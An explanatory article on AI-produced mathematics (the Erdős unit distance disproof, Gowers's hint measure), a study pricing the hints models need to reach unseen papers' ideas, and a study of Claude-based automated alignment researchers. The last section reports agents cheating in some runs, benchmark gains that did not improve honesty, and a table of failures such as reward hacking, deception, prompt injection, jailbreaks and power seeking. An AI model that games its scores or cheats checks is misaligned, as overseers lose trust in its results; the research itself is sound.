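The success rate on one solved problem doesn't show how often models succeed on problems in general. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Google said that its system had solved nine open Erdős problems. The system had tried 353, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, so it solved about 2.5 percent. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the companion paper, warns that people hear about the correct proof but not about the times a model's claimed proof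 was wrong.

Some apparent solutions also turn out to be old. In January a team led by Google DeepMind solved four Erdős problems and found forgotten solutions to nine more. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student at Cambridge, announced that a model had solved Problem 333, and a few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had answered it in 1977. No one has found an earlier disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which many specialists had been following for decades.

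### How remote the association was

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, suggests in the companion paper why people had missed the construction. A good mathematician would have had to:

1. spend a lot of time on the unit distance problem;
2. seriously try to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős had often said he believed it;
3. think it worth generalising Erdős's grid to other number systems, and spend a long time trying; and
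4. know enough about towers of number systems to see that existing theory would finish the job.

None of these conditions is very rare on its own. But if one mathematician in ten met each of them, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would meet all four.

Among the nine contributors to the companion paper, some knew the problem and others knew the remedy, much as in Swanson's situation. Noga Alon believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check the proof because he knew about the towers, had little experience with the problem. Arul Shankar and Wood, also number theorists, had never heard of it.

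Jacob Tsimerman came closest. At a colleague's suggestion, he had briefly looked for a counterexample using varying number systems whose degree stayed bounded. He had also thought of letting the degree grow, but calls this "a very scary dynamic" that often fails and takes a lot of time. It requires many choices, such as how large the primes should be and how much they should split, and it is hard to keep a sense of which ones matter.

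Will Sawin explains why the route would have looked hopeless, though he doesn't say that he had tried it himself. The natural generalisation replaces the Gaussian integers with another fixed number system and takes more and more points, but Tao's estimate shows that this gives Erdős's result again. Someone who tried one system after another would see no improvement and have no reason to expect that a growing sequence of them would behave differently.

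The tools were well known. Hendrik Lenstra had used towers of number systems in the 1980s to build error-correcting codes, and Simon Litsyn and Michael Tsfasman used them in 1987 to pack spheres densely in many dimensions. Number theorists had already worked out how to make chosen primes split throughout a tower. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had sorted ideals into classes in a similar way for another problem. But a high-dimensional grid is an obvious thing to try in coding and sphere packing because those problems are high-dimensional, and it is much less obvious for points in a plane.

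Erdős's own grid also reduces the distance. Anyone who describes it with Gaussian integers is already doing algebraic number theory, so the remote part was the move to growing degree. Tao describes a third construction, found later with Anthropic's Mythos model, that falls between the other two:

| Construction | Degree of the number system | Number of primes | Pairs one unit apart |
|---|---|---|---|
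| Erdős | Fixed | Grows | *n*<sup>1 + *c*/log log *n*</sup> |
| Mythos | Grows | Grows | *n*<sup>1 + *c*/log log log *n*</sup> |
| OpenAI | Grows | Fixed | *n*<sup>1 + δ</sup> |

The Mythos construction makes its number systems by adding square roots of ordinary primes, and Tao needs much less theory to explain it. He can easily imagine a history in which people or an AI found it first and then improved it with towers, reaching the same result in two smaller steps.

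This was a real remote association, though perhaps not an extremely remote one. Nobody had connected the towers to the problem, and the connection settled a question that had been open for 80 years. Almost every part of the proof has a precedent. In that respect it resembles the hit papers in the citation study by Uzzi and colleagues, which had mostly conventional references and a few unusual pairings. Wood objects that the model's write-up left out some closely related earlier work. The missing citations make the ideas harder to trace, but the omitted work doesn't contain the connection.

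The connection also led to another result within days, when Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues used related methods to disprove a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture, which concerns how few different sums and products a set of numbers can have. Bloom had already thought about that problem quite a lot. Smithsonian magazine quotes him as saying that people are "willing to try a bit harder" after learning that a solution might be possible. Wood similarly thinks that the companion paper's contributors could have found the unit distance counterexample themselves in about the time they spent studying the AI's version, but that without the AI nobody would have had a reason to bring them together.

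### Gowers's measure of difficulty

Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished. He was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it. He thought a proof would have needed a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

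To make this difference more precise, Gowers proposes measuring a proof by the length of the shortest string of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. He developed the idea with colleagues and calls it "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". Ordinary Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Here the expert replaces the computer, so the hints can leave out anything the expert already knows.

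An expert could do without a hint of *k* bits by trying all 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible strings. Gowers therefore suggests a measure such as

difficulty = 2<sup>*k*</sup> + *t*

where *t* is the time the expert needs once the hints are available. Replacing a 10-bit hint means trying about a thousand strings, and replacing a 20-bit hint means trying about a million. By this measure, a proof that needs several separate ideas is much harder than one that needs a single idea of the same kind, because the possibilities multiply.

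He imagines a shared book of hints in which the most useful ones have the shortest codes. For the unit distance problem, he suggests three:

1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Take the best known construction and generalise it.
3. Try a sequence of number fields of increasing degree, but keep the primes bounded in size.

The first hint, to look for a counterexample, needs only one bit in the book, since the alternative is to look for a proof. But most experts would have learned much more than one bit from it. Gowers had thought about the problem a little, but he considered the conjecture unlikely to be false, and it had never occurred to him to try to disprove it. If an expert gave the conjecture a 2 percent chance of being false, the hint would give them log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.02), or about 5.6 bits. Shi and Evans used the same quantity, surprisal, to measure the novelty of a paper.

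The second hint is so generic that it should have a very short code. The third hint, which Sawin suggested, contains most of the remote association. It looks long, but an expert who had followed the second hint would already be thinking about number fields, so much of it would be redundant. Sawin thought the third hint would help a lot, though an expert might need more to finish.

Gowers concludes that the full list of hints is fairly short. He guesses that an expert would have needed a much longer list to reach Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem, because their proof combined several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the question. He thinks AI may have an advantage on problems that need few hints, since it knows a vast amount of mathematics and can pursue unlikely ideas. He calls all of this wild speculation.

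The measure is useful because it separates the remoteness of an idea from the labour of working it out. It is hard to apply, though, because whoever writes the hint book will have seen the proof and will tend to think the necessary hints are obvious. The result also depends on the expert, since a number theorist new to the problem would need different hints from a geometer who had worked on it for years.

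The comparison with Guth and Katz is nearly true by definition, since more surprising ideas need more hints, but later results can test whether AI is confined to proofs with short lists of hints. Gowers doubted that any such limit would last. He bet that AI would soon solve problems that people would struggle to dismiss as easier than expected.

### Proofs that came before and after

In April 2026, a month before the unit distance disproof, an AI-generated proof settled Erdős Problem 1196. The problem concerns primitive sets, in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. The proof fits the picture of a single surprising idea because it used a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current position.

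The process starts at a large number and repeatedly moves to a smaller number that divides the current one, as in 630, 126, 63, 21, 7, 1. Each number divides all the earlier ones, so the process can land on at most one member of a primitive set. In this example, it lands on 21 and then can't reach 2, 5 or 9. The chances of landing on each member therefore add up to at most 1, which limits how large the set can be.

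"Walk down the divisors at random" would be a short hint. The two subjects aren't very far apart either, because mathematicians have applied probability to divisibility since the 1930s, and Erdős was one of the pioneers. The solution was still valuable enough for Tao and other established mathematicians to write a paper on it in May with Barreto and his friend Liam Price, who had left college without a degree. According to Quanta Magazine, Price gets solutions from chatbots by having a fresh copy check each attempt, although he says he can't verify the results himself.

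Wouter van Doorn, another regular contributor to Bloom's website, told Quanta Magazine that many of his recent papers should be credited mostly to AI, because he hadn't come up with the ideas in them. He contributes by simplifying and generalising the proofs. People did the same for the unit distance proof, whose original version controlled many primes where one would have been enough.

The results of the following months are harder to explain by a short hint and a neglected problem. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of the primes, lie on one line. Norman Levinson proved in 1974 that at least a third of them do, and Brian Conrey raised this to two-fifths in 1989. The record had since risen only to 41.6 percent when, in August, an AI proof raised it to 67.2 percent. A jump of that size after decades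 of tiny gains suggests a new idea, or at least the removal of an obstacle that had stopped everyone. One good idea could have had this effect, so the jump doesn't suggest that the proof needed several.

A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem appeared in September. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow in three dimensions can break down. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November and made August's bound obsolete.

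The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best test of the explanations that mathematicians gave in May. Litt had suggested that the unit distance problem stayed open partly because people believed the wrong answer, and partly because those working on it didn't know the relevant field. Neither reason applies well to the Riemann hypothesis, since most mathematicians correctly believed it and leading number theorists had been trying to prove it since 1859. It was also the kind of proof Gowers had been relieved not to see. His bet that AI progress would continue has therefore held up better than the idea that AI's advantage is confined to overlooked counterexamples.

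Even so, a problem can go unsolved long enough to become famous and still need only a few hints, as the unit distance problem did. To compare the proofs properly, mathematicians would have to write the shortest hints they can for each and test them on experts who haven't seen the solution. Such experts will soon be hard to find for the Riemann hypothesis, but a model whose training ended before the proof appeared could take their place, much as GPT-5.5 did in Ma's test. One experiment on research papers has already measured hints in bits.

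## How many hints a model needs to reach the idea of a future paper

In *Priced Guidance*, Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) measured how much help a model needs to reach the main idea of a paper it has never seen. Gowers proposed roughly the same thing for proofs. Their method resembles Twenty Questions, except that each answer counts as a certain amount of help.

### A price for every answer

The model being tested, called the *generator*, writes multiple-choice questions about the hidden paper and assigns a probability to each answer in advance. A second model, the *guide*, has a summary of the paper but can communicate only by picking one of the offered answers. If the generator gave that answer probability *p*, the answer counts as −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits. An answer with a probability of one half counts as one bit, and an answer with a probability of one in a thousand counts as about ten.

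Wen and colleagues illustrate this with ResNet, an image-recognition network from 2015 in which each group of layers learns a correction to its input. In their made-up run, the generator first generates a question about which field the idea belongs to, with probabilities of 0.45 for language processing, 0.30 for computer vision and 0.25 for robotics. The guide picks computer vision, which counts as −log<sub>2</sub> 0.30 = 1.74 bits. Two more answers bring the total to 7.38 bits, and the generator then produces the right idea.

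A judge model decides whether the proposed idea matches the paper. If it accepts the idea in only some of its evaluations, the generator's total in bits increases. For example, passing two evaluations out of three adds −log<sub>2</sub>(2/3), or about 0.58 bits.

### From bits to a probability

The same generator can also run without a guide by drawing each answer at random with the probabilities it gave. In the ResNet example, it would draw computer vision 30 percent of the time and all three of the guide's answers about one time in 167 (a probability of 2<sup>−7.38</sup>). When it drew all three, it would have the same information as in the guided run and could propose the same idea.

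Wen and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If *K* is the cost of a guided run, then

chance of reaching the idea without a guide ≥ average of 2<sup>−*K*</sup> ≥ 2<sup>−(average *K*)</sup>

The generator's reasoning involves chance, so the proof first fixes all of its random choices. The answers alone then determine what the generator does. The probability that an unguided run draws the same answers as the guide is the product of the answers' individual probabilities, which is 2<sup>−*K*</sup> once the judge's pass rate is included. Other sequences of answers may lead to the same idea, so the chance of reaching it is at least this high. Averaging over the random choices gives the first inequality.

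The second holds because runs that need fewer bits count for more when one averages probabilities. If half the runs need 4 bits and half need 8, the average probability is the mean of 1/16 and 1/256, or about 3.3 percent, while the average of 6 bits corresponds to a probability of 1.6 percent.

However clever the guide is, the result remains valid, because the generator receives only answers whose bits are counted. A better guide reaches the idea in fewer bits and so raises the lower bound on the model's chance of producing it. The guide can also return to an earlier question and try again, although a second attempt from the same answer adds about 5.3 bits. The method can therefore put a lower bound on chances far too small to measure by running the model repeatedly until it succeeds.

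### The test on 87 papers

Wen and colleagues used papers that had topped the daily list on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and research, between May 1 and September 6, 2026. They excluded any paper that one of the models could largely describe from its title. The models listed for this check include Claude Fable 5 instead of Fable 5.1, the version they tested, so a little memorised material could remain. If the best models had seen the earlier papers in training, they might have found the later ones harder, but taken together they found the later papers no harder than the earlier ones.

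Each run began with a walk down a tree of 3,035 deep-learning topics, then a choice among 11 kinds of contribution, such as a method or a dataset. The generator then built up a draft of the idea by asking about its details or searching for missing keywords.

The judge counted the generator's idea as a *directional* match if it was concrete and sensible, was the same type of idea as the paper's, and addressed the same problem. To match in *essence*, the idea also had to include the paper's central object and the mechanism or principle that defines that object.

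One of the papers, DelTA, is about training a model with a single reward at the end of a long answer, which leaves it unclear which words deserve the credit. After 21.6 bits, Claude Opus 5 reached a directional match by proposing to restart the answer from several points and see how often each restart succeeded. Claude needed 46.4 bits to reach the essence, which was to compare the change each word would make to the model's weights with the changes favoured by correct and by incorrect answers.

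The table shows how many hints per paper each model needed to match half of the 87 papers, counting a failure as needing infinitely many. The last column shows how many papers the model matched in essence with any number of hints.

| Model | Direction (bits) | Essence (bits) | Papers matched in essence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.2 | 69.9 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.4 | 70.4 | 74 |
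| GPT-6 Astra | 57.6 | 71.6 | 77 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.7 | 94.7 | 76 |
| GLM 5.3 | 59.9 | 102.4 | 56 |
| Mixture of the first three | 43.2 | 55.8 | 85 |

Needing 69.9 bits of hints guarantees a chance of only about 9 × 10<sup>−22</sup> per unguided attempt. Even the 47.4 bits needed for a directional match correspond to a chance of about 5 × 10<sup>−15</sup>. The three leading models need nearly the same number of bits to match the essence of a typical paper, but they differ more on hard ones. To match 80 percent of the papers, Fable 5.1 needed 104.3 bits and Opus 5 needed 141.3.

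Some runs may have failed only because they reached their spending limit, $50 for the generator and $15 for the guide. The judge is also a language model, and Wen and colleagues noticed that some of the ideas it was given were vaguely worded. If it accepted ideas too easily, the true number of hints needed is higher.

### Paying for missing concepts

For the 74 papers that Opus 5 matched in essence, Wen and colleagues worked out what it had spent its bits on:

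| What the generator paid for | Average cost (bits) |
|---|---|
| Topic | 11.6 |
| Kind of contribution | 3.5 |
| Missing keywords | 43.7 |
| Other questions and corrections | 5.2 |
| Submitting, retrying and changing standard | 8.2 |
| Total | 72.2 |

Specifying the topic and kind of contribution together takes only about 15 bits. A researcher who asks a model for a new method on a particular topic has already supplied that much information.

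Missing keywords require far more hinting. To find one, the generator first lists 16 kinds of concept, and the guide picks the right one. The generator then lists 64 phrases of that kind. If none is right, the guide can reveal the first two letters of the correct phrase as a further hint, and the generator tries to complete it.

About 80 percent of the keywords were somewhere on the model's list of 64 guesses, though typically not among the first few. Wen and colleagues' conclusion that the concepts a model needs are typically outside its initial guesses therefore holds only for those first few. The keywords on the list took about 12 bits each, including the bits used to choose the kind of concept. The other 20 percent needed letter hints and took about 38 bits each, so they accounted for almost half of the bits used on keywords. Given the kind of concept, the model could usually name the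 right one, but it gave that concept little more weight than dozens of others.

This looks like a problem with finding, one of the three abilities behind a remote association. But the number of hints needed can't fully separate finding from relating, because some keywords contain the relation. For example, one keyword for DelTA was "cross-rollout gradient contrast", which practically describes the method. The guide also does nearly all the selecting, whereas an unguided model that produced the right idea would still have to recognise it among its other ideas.

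### What made the ideas cheaper

The largest improvement came from further training. GLM 5.2 and GLM 5.3 share a base model and differ only in later training. On a separate set of 40 papers, the median number of bits needed for a directional match fell from 100.6 with GLM 5.2 to 53.4 with GLM 5.3. The base model had therefore probably learned much of what it needed, and later training made that knowledge easier to use. But GLM 5.3 may also just be better at assigning sensible probabilities, which would lower the number because a model that is confident in wrong answers needs more bits to reach the right ones.

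Mixing models also helped. The mixture picks one of the three models at random and lets it play alone, so its cost is

*K*<sub>mix</sub> = −log<sub>2</sub>[(2<sup>−*K*<sub>1</sub></sup> + 2<sup>−*K*<sub>2</sub></sup> + 2<sup>−*K*<sub>3</sub></sup>) / 3]

The mixture needs at most log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.6, more bits than whichever of the three models needs the fewest. On a paper about training data for robots, for example, Fable 5.1 needed 70.6 bits, Opus 5 needed 39.8 and Astra needed 30.7, so the mixture needed 32.3.

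Across all the papers, mixing lowered the median for essence by 14.1 bits compared with the best single model, which multiplies the guaranteed chance by about 18,000. Some of this gain is luck, because the number of bits the same model needs for a paper varies from run to run, and a mixture benefits from whichever run went well. But mixing two runs of Opus 5 on the 40 other papers reduced the bits needed by only 2.2, so most of the gain probably came from real differences between the models. Models often combine ideas in similar ways, as KOMBINE showed, but they evidently differ in which papers are hard for them.

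Longer reasoning did little to reduce the hints a model needed. Raising Opus 5 from high to maximum effort increased the median it needed for direction from 45.0 to 54.6 bits, although it then matched all 40 papers instead of 39. For Fable 5.1, the same change reduced the median by 2.3 bits, not much more than the 1.4-bit difference between two identical runs of Opus 5. Thinking longer about one draft apparently doesn't help a model find the missing concept. Submitting eight ideas at once, with a probability for each, reduced the hints Astra needed by about 10 bits for direction but by almost nothing for essence.

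### One target among many good ideas

The figure 9 × 10<sup>−22</sup> is a lower bound on a model's chance of reaching one particular published idea, not its chance of having a good idea. A model could produce a better idea on every attempt and still never match the target. Opus 5's first proposal for DelTA, for example, was a different answer to the same problem, so it would not count as a match under the essence standard however well it worked.

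Wen and colleagues compare this with ordinary writing. GLM 5.3 needs 1,147 bits to reproduce a typical summary of one of the papers word for word, but that doesn't mean it can't write summaries. The comparison is helpful but makes the models look slightly better than it should, because there are far more ways to word a summary than there are ideas to put in it, and the judge already treats different wordings of an idea as the same. The number of good ideas a model could reach depends on how many exist, which nobody knows.

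An idea isn't necessarily insightful just because a model needs many hints to reach it. Specifying a random pair from a list of 10,000 nouns takes about 25.6 bits of information, and most such pairs are worthless. In the experiment, no model reached even a directional match for the report on Kimi K3, a large language model. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the number of separate techniques it combines. A paper can be hard to guess because it contains a surprising connection or many arbitrary choices, and the total amount of hinting doesn't distinguish between these cases.

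The experiment had no human baseline, so researchers can use the figures to rank models and track their progress, but not to judge whether 70 bits is good. If specialists who hadn't seen the papers also needed about 70 bits, that number would mostly reflect how hard published ideas are to predict. If they needed 40, they would be about a billion times as likely as the models to reach a given idea, by this bound. Researchers could run the comparison by having specialists ask the questions and state the probabilities, with the same guide and judge. They would have to do it soon after each paper appeared, before the specialists had read it.

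### Benchmarks that give help for free

Other benchmarks also give models hints about what to propose, but they don't measure how much information the hints provide. *Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced LiveIdeaBench, which gives the model a keyword. The keyword only sets the subject, because the benchmark has no target paper. In a test with a target, the right keyword could provide 38 bits, as it did when Opus 5 needed letter hints.

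In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models summaries of two "parent" papers and asked for the main insight of a later paper that combined them. A model that had read the later paper chose the parents. Picking the right pair from a million papers, with no idea where to look, would take about 39 bits of information. He-Yueya and colleagues acknowledge that they test only how well a model combines papers, not how it would find them.

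Even when given the parent papers, the models did poorly. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scored an average of 4.75 out of 10 for similarity to the real insight, which means it got roughly the right topic but missed the central contribution. The far larger Gemini 3 Pro did about as well. After training on about 10,000 examples from language research, Qwen3-4B scored 34 percent higher than Gemini 3 Pro and also improved in fields it hadn't trained on. Models therefore seem able to learn to relate two given papers, though the training rewarded similarity to published insights rather than whether an insight works.

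*Reconstruction* (Chen, Fei and colleagues, 2026) gave models more help. For each of 643 papers in six fields, a model received the titles and abstracts of the earlier papers in that paper's bibliography and proposed five ideas. Claude Opus 4.8, the best single model, matched the paper's real idea with 13.3 percent of its proposals. A group of four models that reviewed one another's ideas and chose the best in a tournament reached 36.0 percent. But the group had at least one match for only 57.1 percent of papers, compared with 55.1 percent for the best single models, so it mostly found more versions of ideas that one model could already reach.

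A success rate of 13.3 percent corresponds to only 2.9 bits. Subtracting 2.9 from 70 wouldn't give the exact value of a bibliography, because the two experiments used different papers, models and judges, and Chen and colleagues haven't checked their judges against people. But a bibliography is clearly a very large hint, because researchers finish it after they have the idea. Anyone who saw the references for Swanson's hypothesis would find papers on fish oil next to papers on Raynaud's, with most of the work of finding the connection already done. Models in the earlier comparison also had a large hint, since they received the papers behind a published idea and mostly proposed bridges between them.

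The number of papers that count as a match matters as much as the hints. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models recent papers on a machine-learning topic and asked for five ideas that researchers would soon pursue. An idea counted as a hit if it matched any of the papers on the topic from roughly the next four months, which numbered 313 on average. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model released in 2024, had at least one hit 94.9 percent of the time when given a short summary of recent research. GPT-4.1, working directly from the abstracts, did so 48.7 percent of the time.

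The small model probably isn't the better forecaster. When Li and colleagues had the forecasts assessed without reference to the results, the Qwen2.5 models' forecasts were broader, and a broad forecast can match many papers while predicting little. Some of the difference also came from the summary, which raised GPT-4.1's own rate to 75.6 percent.

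## Automated researchers set to work on ten alignment failures

A model that can rarely guess a published idea might still find a useful one if it can run experiments. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on alignment research. They had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to correct each of ten common kinds of model misbehavior. The agents made progress on all ten, and their best methods scored higher than ideas from experienced human researchers. But most of the methods were variations on published ones.

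### The research loop

Five *automated alignment researchers* (AARs), agents that propose, run and refine alignment experiments with little human direction, worked on each failure in parallel. Before they began, four other agents surveyed earlier work and wrote a short recipe for each method they found. Each AAR then repeated these steps for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving:

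1. It read the survey and the results so far, searched the web, and ranked a few candidate methods.
2. It described the best candidate in a short paper with at least five references and no results.
3. Monitoring models checked the code against the rules and against the paper.
4. The AAR trained a small model with the method for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scored the trained model, and the result went to a forum that all five AARs could read.

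The small models had 2 to 7 billion parameters. The AARs could not train a small model on benchmark questions or have it imitate Claude or any other larger model. About three-quarters of the methods used the small model's own answers instead. Claude reviewed the 1,601 runs afterwards and found cheating in 2.4 percent of them, none of which produced a winning method.

### Scoring a fix

Benchmarks can measure all ten failures, so research on them is relatively safe to automate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's errors are much harder to catch in work that only people can judge.

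The AARs had three to five benchmarks to improve for each failure. On each benchmark,

gap closed = (trained model's score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If training raises a benchmark score from 0.4 to 0.7 and a perfect score is 1, it closes half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark. With three benchmarks, closing 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of the gap gives 0.43, while the ordinary average would be 0.63. If a method leaves even one benchmark unimproved, its overall score is zero.

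Methods also scored zero if they clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. This check was lenient, since a method usually failed only if a score dropped by more than about 11 points. The winning methods made models worse at following instructions for all ten alignment failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but it would be surprising if all ten were.

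Chen and colleagues then tried the best methods on larger models and on a benchmark that the AARs had never seen. They also ran audits with Petri, an open-source tool in which one model improvises difficult conversations and a judge scores the worst behavior in each from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

### Results on the ten failures

The table shows the share of the gap that the best method closed, with the best human idea for comparison where there was one. The human figures do not account for the check for damage to general abilities, which some of the human ideas failed. All the figures come from the first version of the report, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later dropped "reliably" from the title and added "well-characterized".

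| Failure | What the model does wrong | Agents' best method | Best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 68% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% | 15% |
| Jailbreaks | Agrees to harmful requests in disguise | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 0% |
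| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | – |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an advantage | 41% | 23% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | – |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 12% |

For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and in the Petri audits the trained models behaved better in almost every comparison.

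However, the last part of the search may have added little. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from several points in the ranking. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. The AARs had kept raising the benchmark score without making the model more honest in conversation. Prompt injection showed nearly the same pattern, with scores of 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

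Having several benchmarks also mattered. When the researchers gave three teams only one jailbreak benchmark each, every team's winner did well on that team's benchmark but made almost no difference, on average, on three others.

In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 percent of the gap in Petri audits. Anthropic reports 72 percent for the released version. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods, and its best dataset contained about 2,400 examples. This search used Petri as the score, so the audit was no longer an independent check.

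### Twenty-eight researchers against a search

To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. All of them had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

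The people could not test their ideas, which was a serious handicap. One badly chosen setting can make a sound method fail, and with a geometric mean, a zero on one benchmark makes the whole score zero. All nine human ideas for reward hacking and social bias scored zero. The best human proposal for deception described its settings as "starting values to tune", but its author could not tune them. According to Anthropic, the six human ideas for deception closed 20 percent of the gap on average. Since the best closed 68 percent, most of the others must have done badly.

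The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. Benchmarks averaged about 200 questions, so chance moves a score of 50 percent by about 3.5 points (one standard deviation), which is 7 points of the gap. Averaging over four benchmarks halves this. If all 150 methods were equally good, the luckiest would look about 9 points better than it was. Real methods differ in quality, which makes the effect smaller, but luck could still account for some of the 14-point leads on deception and sycophancy. It can't explain the 57-point lead on jailbreaks.

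The hours allow a rough comparison of individual ideas. On jailbreaks, the best human idea closed only 10 percent of the gap, yet the agents needed 14.5 hours to pass it. They tested 152 methods in at most 48 hours, so at a steady pace they had tried at least 45 by then. Suppose that single ideas from agents and people were equally good. The best of all the ideas would then be equally likely to be any of them, so

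chance that the first *m* agent ideas all fall short of the best of *k* human ideas = *k* / (*k* + *m*)

With seven human ideas and 45 agent ideas, this is about 13 percent. The same calculation gives about 15 percent for deception and 11 percent for sycophancy. On these failures, one human idea was probably better than one early attempt by an agent. The reward hacking results suggest the opposite, because the agents had a working method almost immediately and none of the five human ideas worked.

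So the agents won mainly through volume and feedback, both of which were cheap. At the study's rates of $4 an hour for an AAR and $150 an hour for a person, running five AARs for 48 hours costs $960, not counting the graphics processors. One human idea that takes the full eight hours costs $1,200. Paying for an automated search makes sense when a task has a trustworthy score. But the agents' win doesn't show that they have better ideas, and Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, agents should find promising methods, and people should then refine them.

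### Starting the agents from a human idea

In another experiment, the AARs could improve the human ideas. Chen and colleagues ran the search 30 times starting from a human idea and 30 times without one. The AARs first had to implement the idea faithfully, and could then change it, or abandon it if something else clearly worked better. The two sets of runs reached similar scores.

This suggests that agents don't need a person to tell them where to start on problems like these, and that their own starting points were no better than people's. It doesn't show that human ideas are useless, since every run began with a survey of methods people had published.

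On jailbreaks, the researchers also gave each of the five AARs a different human idea. They measured variety as the entropy of the kinds of method in use, which could be at most 3 bits. Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits and teams with one shared idea at 1.5, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, the entropy of a set in which 92 percent of the methods are of one kind and the rest of another. The extra variety didn't improve the final score.

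### Variations on the published methods

Most searches converged on the method that already dominated the literature. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the proposals were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a method published in 2023. On power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable.

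The survey probably encouraged this, because every AAR read the same recipes. It may also have improved results. In two sycophancy runs without internet access, the run with a survey closed 29.4 percent of the gap and the run without one closed 20.7 percent. However, there was only one run of each kind, and repeated runs can differ by more than this.

The winning method for deception is a good example of what the agents added, because it is a clever refinement but not a remote association. Small models often state a fact correctly when asked directly, but contradict it when the user offers a tip for a different answer. The best human proposal and the agents' winner both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. The agents' version added pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia,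 and the other a false one, so the model had to learn to correct falsehoods rather than contradict whatever the user had added.

On sycophancy, most of the gain came from combining techniques. When Chen and colleagues restricted the AARs to plain supervised training, with any data they liked, the best method closed 4.5 percent of the gap. This rose to 18.7 percent when the AARs could also train a model to match the answer probabilities of a frozen copy. With no restrictions, the AARs reached 26.4 percent by adding activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activity as it generates text. The best unrestricted method steered the model away from sycophancy, then trained it to match the steered version. All the parts were already common in this area of research, so combining them was another nearby connection, like most of the bridging ideas that models proposed from lists of papers.

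Across the ten failures, scores rose even though the variety of methods stayed flat or declined slightly. Runs reached about 80 percent of their final score in the first quarter of their length. For a well-studied failure, the standard method may be a good one to build on.

### Demanding novelty

Chen and colleagues also had three Claude models rate how novel the ideas were. The judges had to search for earlier work before scoring an idea from 1 to 100 for its distance from that work and for surprise, meaning how unlikely a researcher would be to think of it:

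| | Distance from earlier work | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 45 | 42 |
| Typical agent ideas | 37 | 33 |
| Agents' winning methods | 42 | 36 |

On the surprise scale, 21 to 40 means an obvious combination of standard techniques, and 41 to 60 means a sensible adaptation that isn't immediately obvious. The human ideas scored slightly higher, whereas reviewers in the first Stanford study had rated the model's ideas as more novel. One likely reason is that the Stanford agent was told to produce novel ideas, while the AARs were trying to raise a score.

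The researchers then added a filter and repeated the search on two of the failures. An AAR could train a model only if Claude Sonnet 5 rated the method above 60 for surprise, the range for ideas that most researchers wouldn't think to try. The AAR could resubmit any number of times.

| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise, human ideas | 36 | 41 |
| Surprise, winner without the filter | 39 | 42 |
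| Surprise, winner with the filter | 64 | 66 |
| Gap closed without the filter | 23% | 41% |
| Gap closed with the filter | 34% | 41% |

(The unfiltered sycophancy search reached its final 26 percent later in the run.)

The rise in surprise was almost guaranteed, because the model that did the filtering was also one of the three judges. An agent with unlimited attempts might also learn to describe an ordinary method in a way that the judge rates as surprising. It is more interesting that the unusual methods worked. The AARs could evidently produce them all along, but the original task gave them no reason to.

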